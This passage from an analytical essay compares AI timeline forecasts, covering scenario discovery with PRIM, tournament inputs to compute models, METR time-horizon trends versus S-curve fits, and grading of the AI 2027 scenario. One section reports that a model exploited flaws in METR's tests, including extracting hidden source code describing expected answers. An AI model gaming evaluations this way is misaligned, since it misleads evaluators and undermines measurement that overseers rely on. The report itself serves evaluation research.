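Scenario discovery is a form of factor mapping. The analyst chooses a result of interest and searches the runs for simple ranges of inputs that produce it. Here that result is a gap of more than three years in either direction, which occurs in seven of the 16 runs. These seven are three of the four runs with R = 8 and g = 2.5, and all four runs with R = 4 and g = 7.

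Analysts judge a region of the inputs by two fractions, which ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, define formally:

coverage = runs of interest inside the region ÷ all runs of interest

density = runs of interest inside the region ÷ all runs inside the region

| Region | Runs inside | Runs of interest inside | Coverage | Density |
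|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the runs | 16 | 7 | 100% | 44% |
| R = 4 and g = 7 | 4 | 4 | 57% | 100% |
| R = 8 and g = 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 43% | 75% |
| Both regions together | 8 | 7 | 100% | 88% |

A region has high coverage if it contains most of the large disagreements, and high density if nearly all the cases in it are large disagreements. Widening a region usually raises its coverage but lowers its density. The third criterion, interpretability, has no agreed measure, so analysts usually count the inputs that a region restricts. Ter Horst and colleagues pass on advice to use no more than three or four regions, with two or three uncertainties in each.

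#### How PRIM finds a region

With 16 runs, one can find the regions by eye. With thousands of runs and dozens of inputs, analysts most often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which works like this:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. List the slices that could come off. For a numerical input, these are a thin slice at the top of its range and another at the bottom. For an input with categories, each category is a slice.
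3. Remove the slice that improves the box most. In the simplest version, this is the one whose removal leaves the highest density.
4. Repeat until the box is small, then test whether putting any slices back would improve it.
5. Choose one box from the series, weighing coverage against density.
6. Set aside the runs in that box and search the rest for a second one.

The method is "patient" because each step removes only a little of the data.

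The 16-run table is hard for PRIM. Each input has only two values, so every cut removes half the runs. Keeping only the runs with R = 4 raises the density from 44% to 50%, but so does keeping only those with g = 7, a = 0.5 or the slowdown. R and g are by far the strongest drivers, yet neither stands out, because a large gap needs a particular combination of the two.

If the program breaks the tie by choosing a = 0.5, it can end up with the box R = 4, g = 7 and a = 0.5. This box has a density of 100% but a coverage of only 29%, and with it the disagreement appears to require slow algorithmic progress. Step 4 can correct this error by adding back the runs with a = 0.8, which doubles the coverage without lowering the density.

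A better solution is to search for each direction of disagreement separately. Only the runs with R = 4 and g = 7 put B more than three years later than T. If these are the runs of interest, keeping only the runs with R = 4, or only those with g = 7, doubles the density from 25% to 50%, while cutting on a or the slowdown leaves it at 25%. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) point out in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* that separate searches can return overlapping regions, so that runs in the overlap have two explanations. They adapted PRIM to handle several kinds of result at once. In this example the two regions can't overlap, because R can't be both 4 and 8.

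#### Switches can look too important

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen also found a problem that affects comparisons of model structures. A switch between two structures, such as exponential and superexponential growth, is a categorical input. Removing one category can discard a large part of the data in a single step, while trimming a numerical input discards only a thin slice.

Suppose that 30 of 100 runs are of interest. Removing one category eliminates 40 runs and leaves 24 runs of interest among 60, a density of 40%. Removing a thin slice of a numerical input eliminates five runs, none of interest, and leaves 30 among 95, a density of 31.6%. The simplest rule maximizes density, so it removes the category and loses six runs of interest. A more lenient rule divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed. This gives 0.25 percentage points per run for the category and 0.32 for the slice,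 so the lenient rule removes the slice.

Under the simplest rule, the way the analyst coded the inputs could cause the search to wrongly identify model structure as the source of a disagreement. In tests on published data, the more lenient rules gave better descriptions of the runs of interest.

#### Boundaries that are not boxes

PRIM describes every region with limits on separate inputs, such as "R above 6 and g below 3". The real boundary between agreement and disagreement is often slanted. Without a slowdown, T is more than three years later than B whenever

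R > (0.7 + a) × (g + 3)

If a is 0.5 and R and g vary over their full ranges, this marks off a triangle in the corner where R is high and g is low. If the runs are spread evenly, the smallest box containing the triangle has a density of 50%, and the largest box inside the triangle has a coverage of 50%.

*Sensitivity Analysis* illustrates this with a model of a polluted lake. Whether a policy keeps the lake clean depends on both how fast phosphorus decays and how fast the lake recycles it, and PRIM's box leaves out many runs on both sides of the slanted boundary. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the result at each point, can draw a slanted boundary. ter Horst and colleagues tested a decision tree that makes slanted cuts and found it did not outperform the standard methods. Slanted rules are also harder to explain, because each one is a weighted sum of several inputs.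 When only two inputs matter, a plot of one against the other is probably best.

### False regions and chosen ranges

A program that tries enough cuts will find some that raise the density by luck. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates three common checks for this, using data from a 2010 study by Bryant and Lempert. They asked when an American target of 25% renewable energy by 2025 would be unacceptably expensive. Of the 882 runs, 89 were too expensive, a density of 10%.

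PRIM could reach 100% density only with six restrictions and 51% coverage. An earlier box in the series had 77% density and 75% coverage with four restrictions: on the supply of cheap biomass, the response of transport demand to price, the price of a backstop supply of biomass, and the cost of making cellulosic biofuel.

- **Resampling.** The analyst repeats the search on random samples of the runs and counts how often each restriction comes back. In ten repeats, the first three restrictions returned every time and the one on production cost returned nine times.
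- **Quasi-p-values.** These estimate how easily chance could produce the gain in density from a restriction. Without the limit on production cost, the box holds 95 runs, of which 68 are of interest. With it, the box holds 87, of which 67 are of interest. If each of those 87 runs had the same 72% chance of being of interest as the wider box, 67 or more would be of interest about 16% of the time. That is too often to count as evidence, although this restriction had passed the resampling check nine times out of ten.
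- **Dropping restrictions.** Without the limit on production cost, coverage rises slightly to 76% and density falls to 72%. The box is also easier to explain.

PRIM then failed to find an acceptable second box, so about a quarter of the expensive runs have no simple explanation. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) builds the second check into the search, which discards any candidate box that fails it. All three checks test whether a result is due to chance in which runs were sampled. They can't detect an error in the models, because it would appear in every sample.

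A more serious objection is that the ranges determine which assumption has the largest effect. In the 16 runs, that assumption is g because it ranges from 2.5 to 7 years. If the bottom-up forecaster narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 years, the effect of g on the difference would fall from 5.9 years to 2.0, and R would have the largest effect even though neither model had changed. A forecaster could make almost any assumption look unimportant by giving it a narrow range.

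The cutoff for a large gap also matters. If only gaps of more than five years count, three runs in this table qualify, and all three have a slowdown, even though the slowdown has almost no effect on the average difference.

Analysts can't avoid these choices, but they can show how much their results depend on them. *Sensitivity Analysis* recommends repeating a study with progressively wider ranges of futures to see how the conclusions change. A threshold, unlike a ranking, doesn't depend on the range. For example, with a = 0.5, g = 2.5 and no slowdown, T is more than three years later than B whenever R is above 6.6.

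### One unknown or two

So far R and g have varied independently, which treats the distance in compute as unrelated to the amount of work left. But both may reflect one unknown, the distance to the milestone. A forecaster who thinks effective compute closes the gaps would expect a large R to come with a large g. For that forecaster, a run with R = 4 and g = 7 is impossible because it puts the milestone both near and far.

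The analyst can pair the short distances, 4 and 2.5, and the long ones, 8 and 7. In the eight runs that remain, the models differ by at most 2.5 years, and the average absolute difference falls from 2.9 years to 1.0. All seven large disagreements came from runs that gave one model a short distance and the other a long one.

The two forecasters therefore need to find out whether R and g measure the same distance and, if so, how to convert one into the other. Better data on chip supply or algorithms would do little to bring their dates together.

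However, pairing can assume away the disagreement the analyst set out to study. A bottom-up forecaster might think that effective compute will soon be ample but that long-term memory will still take seven years, because it needs an idea that more compute won't provide. R = 4 with g = 7 describes that view fairly. The copper modellers knew which inputs their models shared, but an analyst of AI forecasts does not, and so should run the comparison with and without pairing and report both results. The seven large gaps are real if the two distances are separate unknowns, but if they are the same unknown, the gaps come from sampling it twice.

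### When one model leaves out the slowdown

B didn't have to include the slowdown. Many capability builds have no input for compute, so suppose that B always takes g years. In the run with R = 8, g = 7, a = 0.5 and a slowdown, T still gives ten years, but B now gives seven instead of 10.6. T's forecast goes from 0.6 years earlier than B's to 3 years later, solely because B can't represent the slowdown.

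Over all 16 runs, the slowdown's average effect on the difference rises from 0.1 to 1.6 years, as large as the effect of algorithmic progress. Sensitivity analysis would now identify the slowdown as a driver of disagreement. In a sense it is, but the two forecasters might hold identical views about chips even though only one of their models has an input for them.

Leaving a factor out of a forecast can also hide a disagreement. With R = 4, g = 7, a = 0.5 and a slowdown, the two dates are 6.3 years apart when B includes the slowdown and 2.7 years apart when it doesn't.

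So before analysts call an assumption a driver of the disagreement, they should check whether both models can represent it. If one can't, they can add a rough version of it to that model, as in the translation above, and see whether the effect survives. If the effect disappears, the difference came from that model leaving the assumption out.

### Tournament inputs in two compute models

The closest thing to this kind of analysis with real forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast questions about catastrophic risks, including several about the cost of AI training. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), written with the institute, puts the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's Biological Anchors model.

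| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

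With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The median was about 2065 at one end of the superforecasters' 90% range and after 2100 at the other.

Growth in spending contributed most to the disagreement, followed by the price of compute. Over 25 years, spending that doubles every 2.5 years grows about a thousandfold before any ceiling applies, while spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows about eightfold. Hadshar traces the difference to two ways of thinking. Cotra estimated how much companies would eventually be willing to spend and projected a path to that level. Many of the superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier.

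Other differences arose because none of the tournament questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly. The forecasters used a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discount that large buyers get, which accounts for most of the gap in FLOP per dollar. They also forecast algorithmic progress in image classification, while Cotra allowed for slower progress towards transformative AI. Adding a similar allowance to their forecasts did not change the results much.

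Hadshar and the institute did the same with Epoch AI's Direct Approach in a second comparison, published in August 2023. They used the default inputs from before the October 2023 update. The ranges in the table are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI's cover 80% of the probability and the tournament's cover 90%.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, OOM a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
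| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth was again the largest driver, with algorithmic progress close behind. The size of the second effect is less certain, because the post elsewhere gives Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress as 0.35 to 0.75.

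Whether an assumption drives disagreement depends on which two forecasts are being compared. The superforecasters' halving time for algorithmic progress, 1.6 years, is about 0.19 OOM a year. That is faster than Cotra assumed and slower than Epoch AI did, so using it makes Cotra's forecast earlier and Epoch AI's later.

When both models used the superforecasters' inputs for spending and algorithms instead of their own, the gap between their medians widened from about 14 years (2050 and 2036) to about 25 (2090 and 2065). This is probably the same effect as in the 16 runs, where any difference in the distance to the milestone took more years to cover when growth was slower. But the inputs did not match completely, since only Cotra's model used the tournament's forecasts of hardware prices.

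#### What swapping inputs leaves out

The last row of the table shows that this method explains little of the disagreement. The superforecasters' own inputs imply a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 in Epoch AI's model and about 35% in Cotra's, but when the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Most of their disagreement with the modellers must come from something other than their forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms.

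Part of the disagreement comes from using different milestones. The institute's question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, whereas Cotra's model calculates when enough compute will be affordable. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there will be cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly, which is still far below 35%.

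The survey answers are also noisy. The same superforecasters gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave of it happening by 2070. But an inconsistency of this size can't explain a gap of 30 or 50 points.

The most plausible remaining explanation is that the superforecasters don't accept the models. Nobody asked them how much compute transformative AI needs, the most important input in Cotra's model, so Hadshar kept Cotra's figures. They also had no way to express doubt that compute is enough, or a belief that AI will lack some ability for decades. Swapping inputs between forecasters can show which numbers matter within a model, but it can't reveal disagreement about the model's structure or about inputs that weren't swapped.

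The share of the difference attributed to each input can also depend on the order of the swaps. In model T, suppose one forecaster has R = 4, a = 0.8 and no slowdown, which gives 2.7 years, and another has R = 8, a = 0.5 and a slowdown, which gives 10 years. Adding the slowdown increases the forecast by 0.3 years if the analyst swaps it first and by 3.3 years if it is swapped last. Averaging over all six orders gives 1.7 years, which is fairer than either figure but isn't the effect that any single forecaster would see.

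### RAND's three cruxes

One can also look for the assumptions that drive the disagreement by reading what forecasters argue about. Sarma and colleagues did this in their review for RAND and found three main cruxes, meaning empirical questions whose answers change people's forecast dates.

| Crux | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Is scaling up current methods enough for AGI, or does it need new ones? | Whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more handle genuinely new tasks, causal reasoning and long projects |
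| Diffusion | How quickly would AGI change the economy? | How much more capable systems fare against regulation, costs and organisational habits |
| Takeoff | How fast would AI improve after reaching human level? | The share of AI research that AI systems carry out |

Sarma and colleagues use the cruxes to explain why people fall into different camps. Those who think scaling is enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think AGI needs targeted innovations expect it from the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may agree with any of these forecasts and still expect the economy to change slowly.

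This is a good list of candidates, and it includes the doubts about model structure that the tournament comparisons left out. But it comes from reading arguments rather than running models, and it counts any assumption that changes a date as a crux. The slowdown in the 16 runs would qualify because it delays both forecasts by about 1.6 years, even though it hardly affects which of them is later.

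Translating the cruxes into model inputs shows which ones could make a compute forecast diverge from a capability build. The strongest candidate is the capability crux, which is whether compute closes the remaining gaps. This is equivalent to whether R and g represent the same unknown. Someone who thinks compute closes the gaps would pair R and g, while someone who disagrees would let them vary separately.

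The diffusion crux can drive the disagreement only if one forecast's milestone requires deployment and the other's requires only that the capability exist. It may also be the hardest crux to resolve, because people are poor judges of how useful AI is to them. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools than without them but believed they had been 20% faster.

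Sarma and colleagues define takeoff as beginning after AI reaches human level, so it can't affect the date of reaching that level. But the process behind takeoff, AI speeding up research, may start well before then and so can affect the date. If only one model includes that speed-up, the speed-up will look like a driver of the disagreement for the same reason that the slowdown did when B left it out.

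Most of the evidence on takeoff is inside AI companies, where outsiders can't check it. Even a rising share of research done by AI would not settle the question, since companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

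## Using observed progress to rule out assumptions

Every run of a forecasting model predicts more than a date. It also implies how fast chips, algorithms or abilities should improve in the meantime, and an analyst can compare those figures with the record long before anyone reaches the milestone. The analyst discards a run if

|predicted value − observed value| > tolerance

and then checks whether the remaining forecasts still disagree. The tolerance has to cover measurement error and also the model's own simplifications. A model that advances a year at a time, for example, can't be expected to match monthly data.

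### Screening the sixteen runs

In seven of the 16 runs of the invented models T and B, the two models' predicted dates for the milestone were more than three years apart. The table shows how different observations would narrow the set of runs. The analyst also discards any run in which either model predicted the milestone by a date that has now passed without it.

| What the analyst learns | Runs left | Of these, more than three years apart |
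|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16 | 7 |
| Algorithms add 0.7 OOM a year, give or take 0.3 | 16 | 7 |
| Algorithms add 0.8 OOM a year, give or take 0.1 | 8 | 3 |
| Nobody has reached the milestone after three and a half years | 5 | 1 |
| The same, and training compute still grows by 0.7 OOM a year | 2 | 0 |

Measuring algorithmic progress precisely removes half the runs, but the share with a large gap falls only from 44% to 38%, because algorithms were not the main reason the two models disagreed. Waiting is more informative here because it eliminates every run with a short list of gaps.

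Screening only tests the runs the analyst included, and the two remaining runs agree partly because the set contained only one long distance for each model. If R could also be 14, T could still give a date 4.7 years later than B's.

Fitting a model selects the one set of values closest to the record and discards the rest, including sets that come almost as close. Screening keeps those sets too, so the analyst can see how much their forecasts differ.

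If few of a model's runs match observed progress, that may be a sign of a problem with the model. In the AI Futures Model, for example, fewer than 4% of runs matched METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Those runs may come from the edges of the input ranges, and the model may be matching the record for the wrong reason.

Forecasters also screen hypotheses informally. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. The newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

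### Why equally good fits diverge

An S-shaped curve with a ceiling L starts out almost identical to an exponential. If the exponential has reached x, the S-curve with the same early growth has reached

x ÷ (1 + x ÷ L)

The S-curve is only 9% below the exponential when the exponential is at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50% below when the exponential reaches the ceiling. With a doubling time of four months, that tenfold growth takes 13 months. To tell the curves apart at the start of those 13 months, a forecaster would have to detect a 9% difference in measurements whose error ranges are often several-fold.

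One reason METR doesn't fit S-curves to time horizons, according to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. METR adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The fit's sensitivity to small differences is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

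### The exponential and the S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's own data to argue that a plateau is just as plausible. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% time horizon h:

log h = β₀ + β₁ × release date

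This is exponential growth, and it explained 98% of the variation. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to h itself:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, came out at 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published.

They also built a model with two component technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning component is the gain from training a model to work through problems, and is zero for models without that training. Each component follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

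Because the components multiply, a new technology can sustain growth as an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially at first, slows as each component levels off, and flattens after the last inflection. A long exponential record is therefore compatible with both hypotheses. Whether growth continues depends on whether another advance as important as reasoning comes next, a question they leave to experts in the field.

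#### How well the curves fit

The mean squared error was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear, because they measure errors in h rather than its logarithm, so the longest horizons dominate. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% counts 36 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by half. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of h, which makes the four-minute miss the larger error.

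Another result in the paper shows how much the fitting method matters. Ge and colleagues also tried exponential growth for both components and got an error of 2,875. This model includes METR's curve as a limiting case, with the reasoning term close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least about as well. Its error is more than eight times as large because they fitted it to the models' success on tasks rather than directly to the horizons.

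They acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They say they aimed to offer a plausible alternative, not to show that growth had stopped.

#### After July 2026

The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, after which the exponential keeps rising and the two-part model levels off. That date has passed, and later measurements have counted more against the fitted curves than against the ideas behind them.

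The single S-curve is the easiest to rule out because later models have exceeded the ceiling it implies. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection. GPT-5 appeared two months after this curve's inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be around four and a half hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

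Mythos Preview's horizon was also well above the other two projections. The exponential doubles GPT-5's horizon every 196 days, the rate METR (2026) calculated for the whole period since 2019, which gives about seven hours by 3 July. The two-part curve was close to the exponential on that date, so it must also have been near seven hours.

The 2026 results rule out the old parameter values, but supporters of either shape can refit their curve, and the refitted forecasts differ as much as the old ones did. An exponential that doubles every four months matches the results, and so does an S-curve with a later inflection and a higher ceiling. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. That is 28 months if each doubling takes four months, or 21 months if the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. If the ceiling is lower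 than 2,000 hours, growth never reaches that level.

The claim about base capability can be tested separately. If base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, it could at most double after that. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models perform when they must answer without written reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT). On 43 benchmarks, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, which had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, base capability would have reached its ceiling by late 2025. The result is evidence against an early plateau, though a trend fitted over seven years could hide a recent slowdown, and training in reasoning may also improve answers given without it.

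### What METR could measure in 2026

The measurement of Mythos Preview is a lower bound, so it can rule out a ceiling of five hours but not one of 50 hours. It also can't show how far above the 196-day trend the model was. METR warns that its tests are unreliable above 16 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, so results on a few tasks can greatly change the estimate.

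In June, METR (2026) got three different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
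| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

If horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes a year and a half. METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Starting from GPT-5, doubling every 196 days gives a horizon of about seven hours for late June 2026, while doubling every four months gives about 14. The interval under METR's usual rule includes both, so even that measurement can't distinguish the slow exponential from the fast one.

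The human task times are also uncertain, but METR treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, or almost five months of progress at the recent rate. Analysts should therefore screen runs on growth rates where they can and allow a much wider tolerance for levels.

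ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and progress on them would look too slow. This could also make exponential growth look like an S-curve.

On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, mainly where a computer can check the answer. This is the most relevant evidence so far on what happened after July, and it favours continued growth on that kind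 of task. But METR had estimated how long the new tasks would take people, so the results could contain the errors that ErnestScribbler describes. Also, less than five months had passed since the curves were due to separate.

### A steadier trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the common scale that Ho and colleagues built, doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Once models master one benchmark, harder ones measure further progress. The best models' scores rose in roughly a straight line, and Ho and colleagues convert its slope into a doubling of the time horizon every four to five months.

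Epoch AI's data to 1 September 2026 show that the trend has continued without a plateau, at about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a slightly faster pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, which agrees with METR's recent trend.

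Analysts can use the index to discard runs in which general progress stalls before then. It is less useful for choosing between an exponential and an S-curve, because the shape depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way degrees Celsius do for heat. A straight line on the index becomes an exponential when plotted in hours. Inflection dates also depend partly on the units. The single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has an inflection in June 2025 when plotted in hours, but none on a logarithmic axis, because its growth rate falls from the beginning. A true plateau would show up on any scale, since new models would stop beating old ones.

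### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures forecasters also compared their AI 2027 scenario with events and estimated that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75%. Kokotajlo had used the earlier figure that April to check his dates, reasoning that the automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events continued at that pace. An event that the scenario placed two years after its publication in April 2025 would arrive after 3.1 years at 65% of the pace, in about May 2028, or after 2.7 years at 75%, in about December 2027.

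But a slower pace doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that half of progress comes from compute and half from algorithms. An overall pace of 65% could mean that both advanced at 65%, that compute advanced as expected while algorithms advanced at 30%, or the reverse. If compute was the problem, new data centres might restore the pace. If algorithms were the problem, the forecasters may have overestimated how much AI was helping researchers, in which case the acceleration later in the scenario would also be too early. Another possibility is that research went exactly as planned but the remaining gaps were larger than expected.

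A single grade also averages over different predictions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts AI's contribution to research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold, which is over two years of progress at one doubling every four months. He uses the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, which he puts at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data.

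The same company's data show fast progress at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. An analyst could keep or discard the same run depending on whether the model is supposed to predict progress at higher or lower success rates.

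The scenario was also faster than the overall medians in *Timelines Forecast*, so a somewhat slower pace is what those forecasters expected.

#### Explaining a speed-up

A speed-up is also hard to trace to its cause. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards. Only the unreleased models rule this out. A forecaster who screened runs against the public record would therefore keep those with a steady rate, while METR's staff would discard them.

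The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

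Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Given the observed progress, someone who doubts that AI supplied much of the labour has to conclude that each unit of effort yields more progress than expected. Forecasters therefore have to revise some stage of the loop, but they can disagree about which one. Davidson thinks the assumption of a severe shortage of experiment compute is now hard to defend, because research has already sped up about twofold without hitting one, but that a shortage could still appear later.

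### Observations that would separate the two kinds of forecast

An observation can help us choose between a top-down and a bottom-up forecast only if the two forecasts predict different results. Both kinds predict that benchmark scores will rise when companies spend more and researchers have good ideas, so most news about AI progress is consistent with either.

| Observation to look for | Top-down forecast | Bottom-up forecast |
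|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows for a year or more | Capability growth slows too | Work on the gaps continues at nearly the same pace |
| Aggregate scores keep rising | The remaining gaps close as they do | One gap can stay open |
| A company trains a far larger model with familiar methods | Several gaps narrow together | Gaps that need new ideas don't move |

If growth in training compute fell from 0.7 to 0.2 OOM a year while algorithms kept adding 0.5, effective compute would grow at 58% of its earlier pace. If the capabilities index slowed in proportion, its growth would fall from 14 points a year to about eight. A six-point difference after one year corresponds to more than one doubling of the time horizon, so analysts could probably detect it. The training pauses of 2026 were too short to produce such a difference.

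This test is limited because benchmarks-and-gaps also credits half of progress to compute, and so predicts a slowdown too. Continued growth would count against both benchmarks-and-gaps and a simple compute forecast, and in favour of capability builds that leave compute out. Better algorithms could also make up for the missing compute, so the analyst has to measure algorithmic progress separately rather than infer it from the scores.

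More evidence bears on whether gaps close at the same time. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The aggregate measures were rising during this period.

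These results are consistent with a forecast based on a list of separate gaps, but they don't yet contradict one based on compute. Performance on a hard task can lag for years and still improve with every larger model. Telling the two forecasts apart requires giving several generations of models the same test to see whether a lagging ability improves as the aggregate rises. Counting the useful evaluations that models design is a poor test because the count stays at zero until a model's designs are good enough to use, however much they improve before then. METR's staff could instead grade each design on a scale.

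The forecasters should agree on the test before they see the results. They might choose an ability such as designing evaluations and specify how much its grade should rise by the time the index has gained another 14 points. If the grade hardly rises, the top-down forecaster would have to add a separate requirement for that ability. If the grade rises in step with the index, and nobody was working on that ability specifically, the bottom-up forecaster would have to stop treating it as a separate gap.
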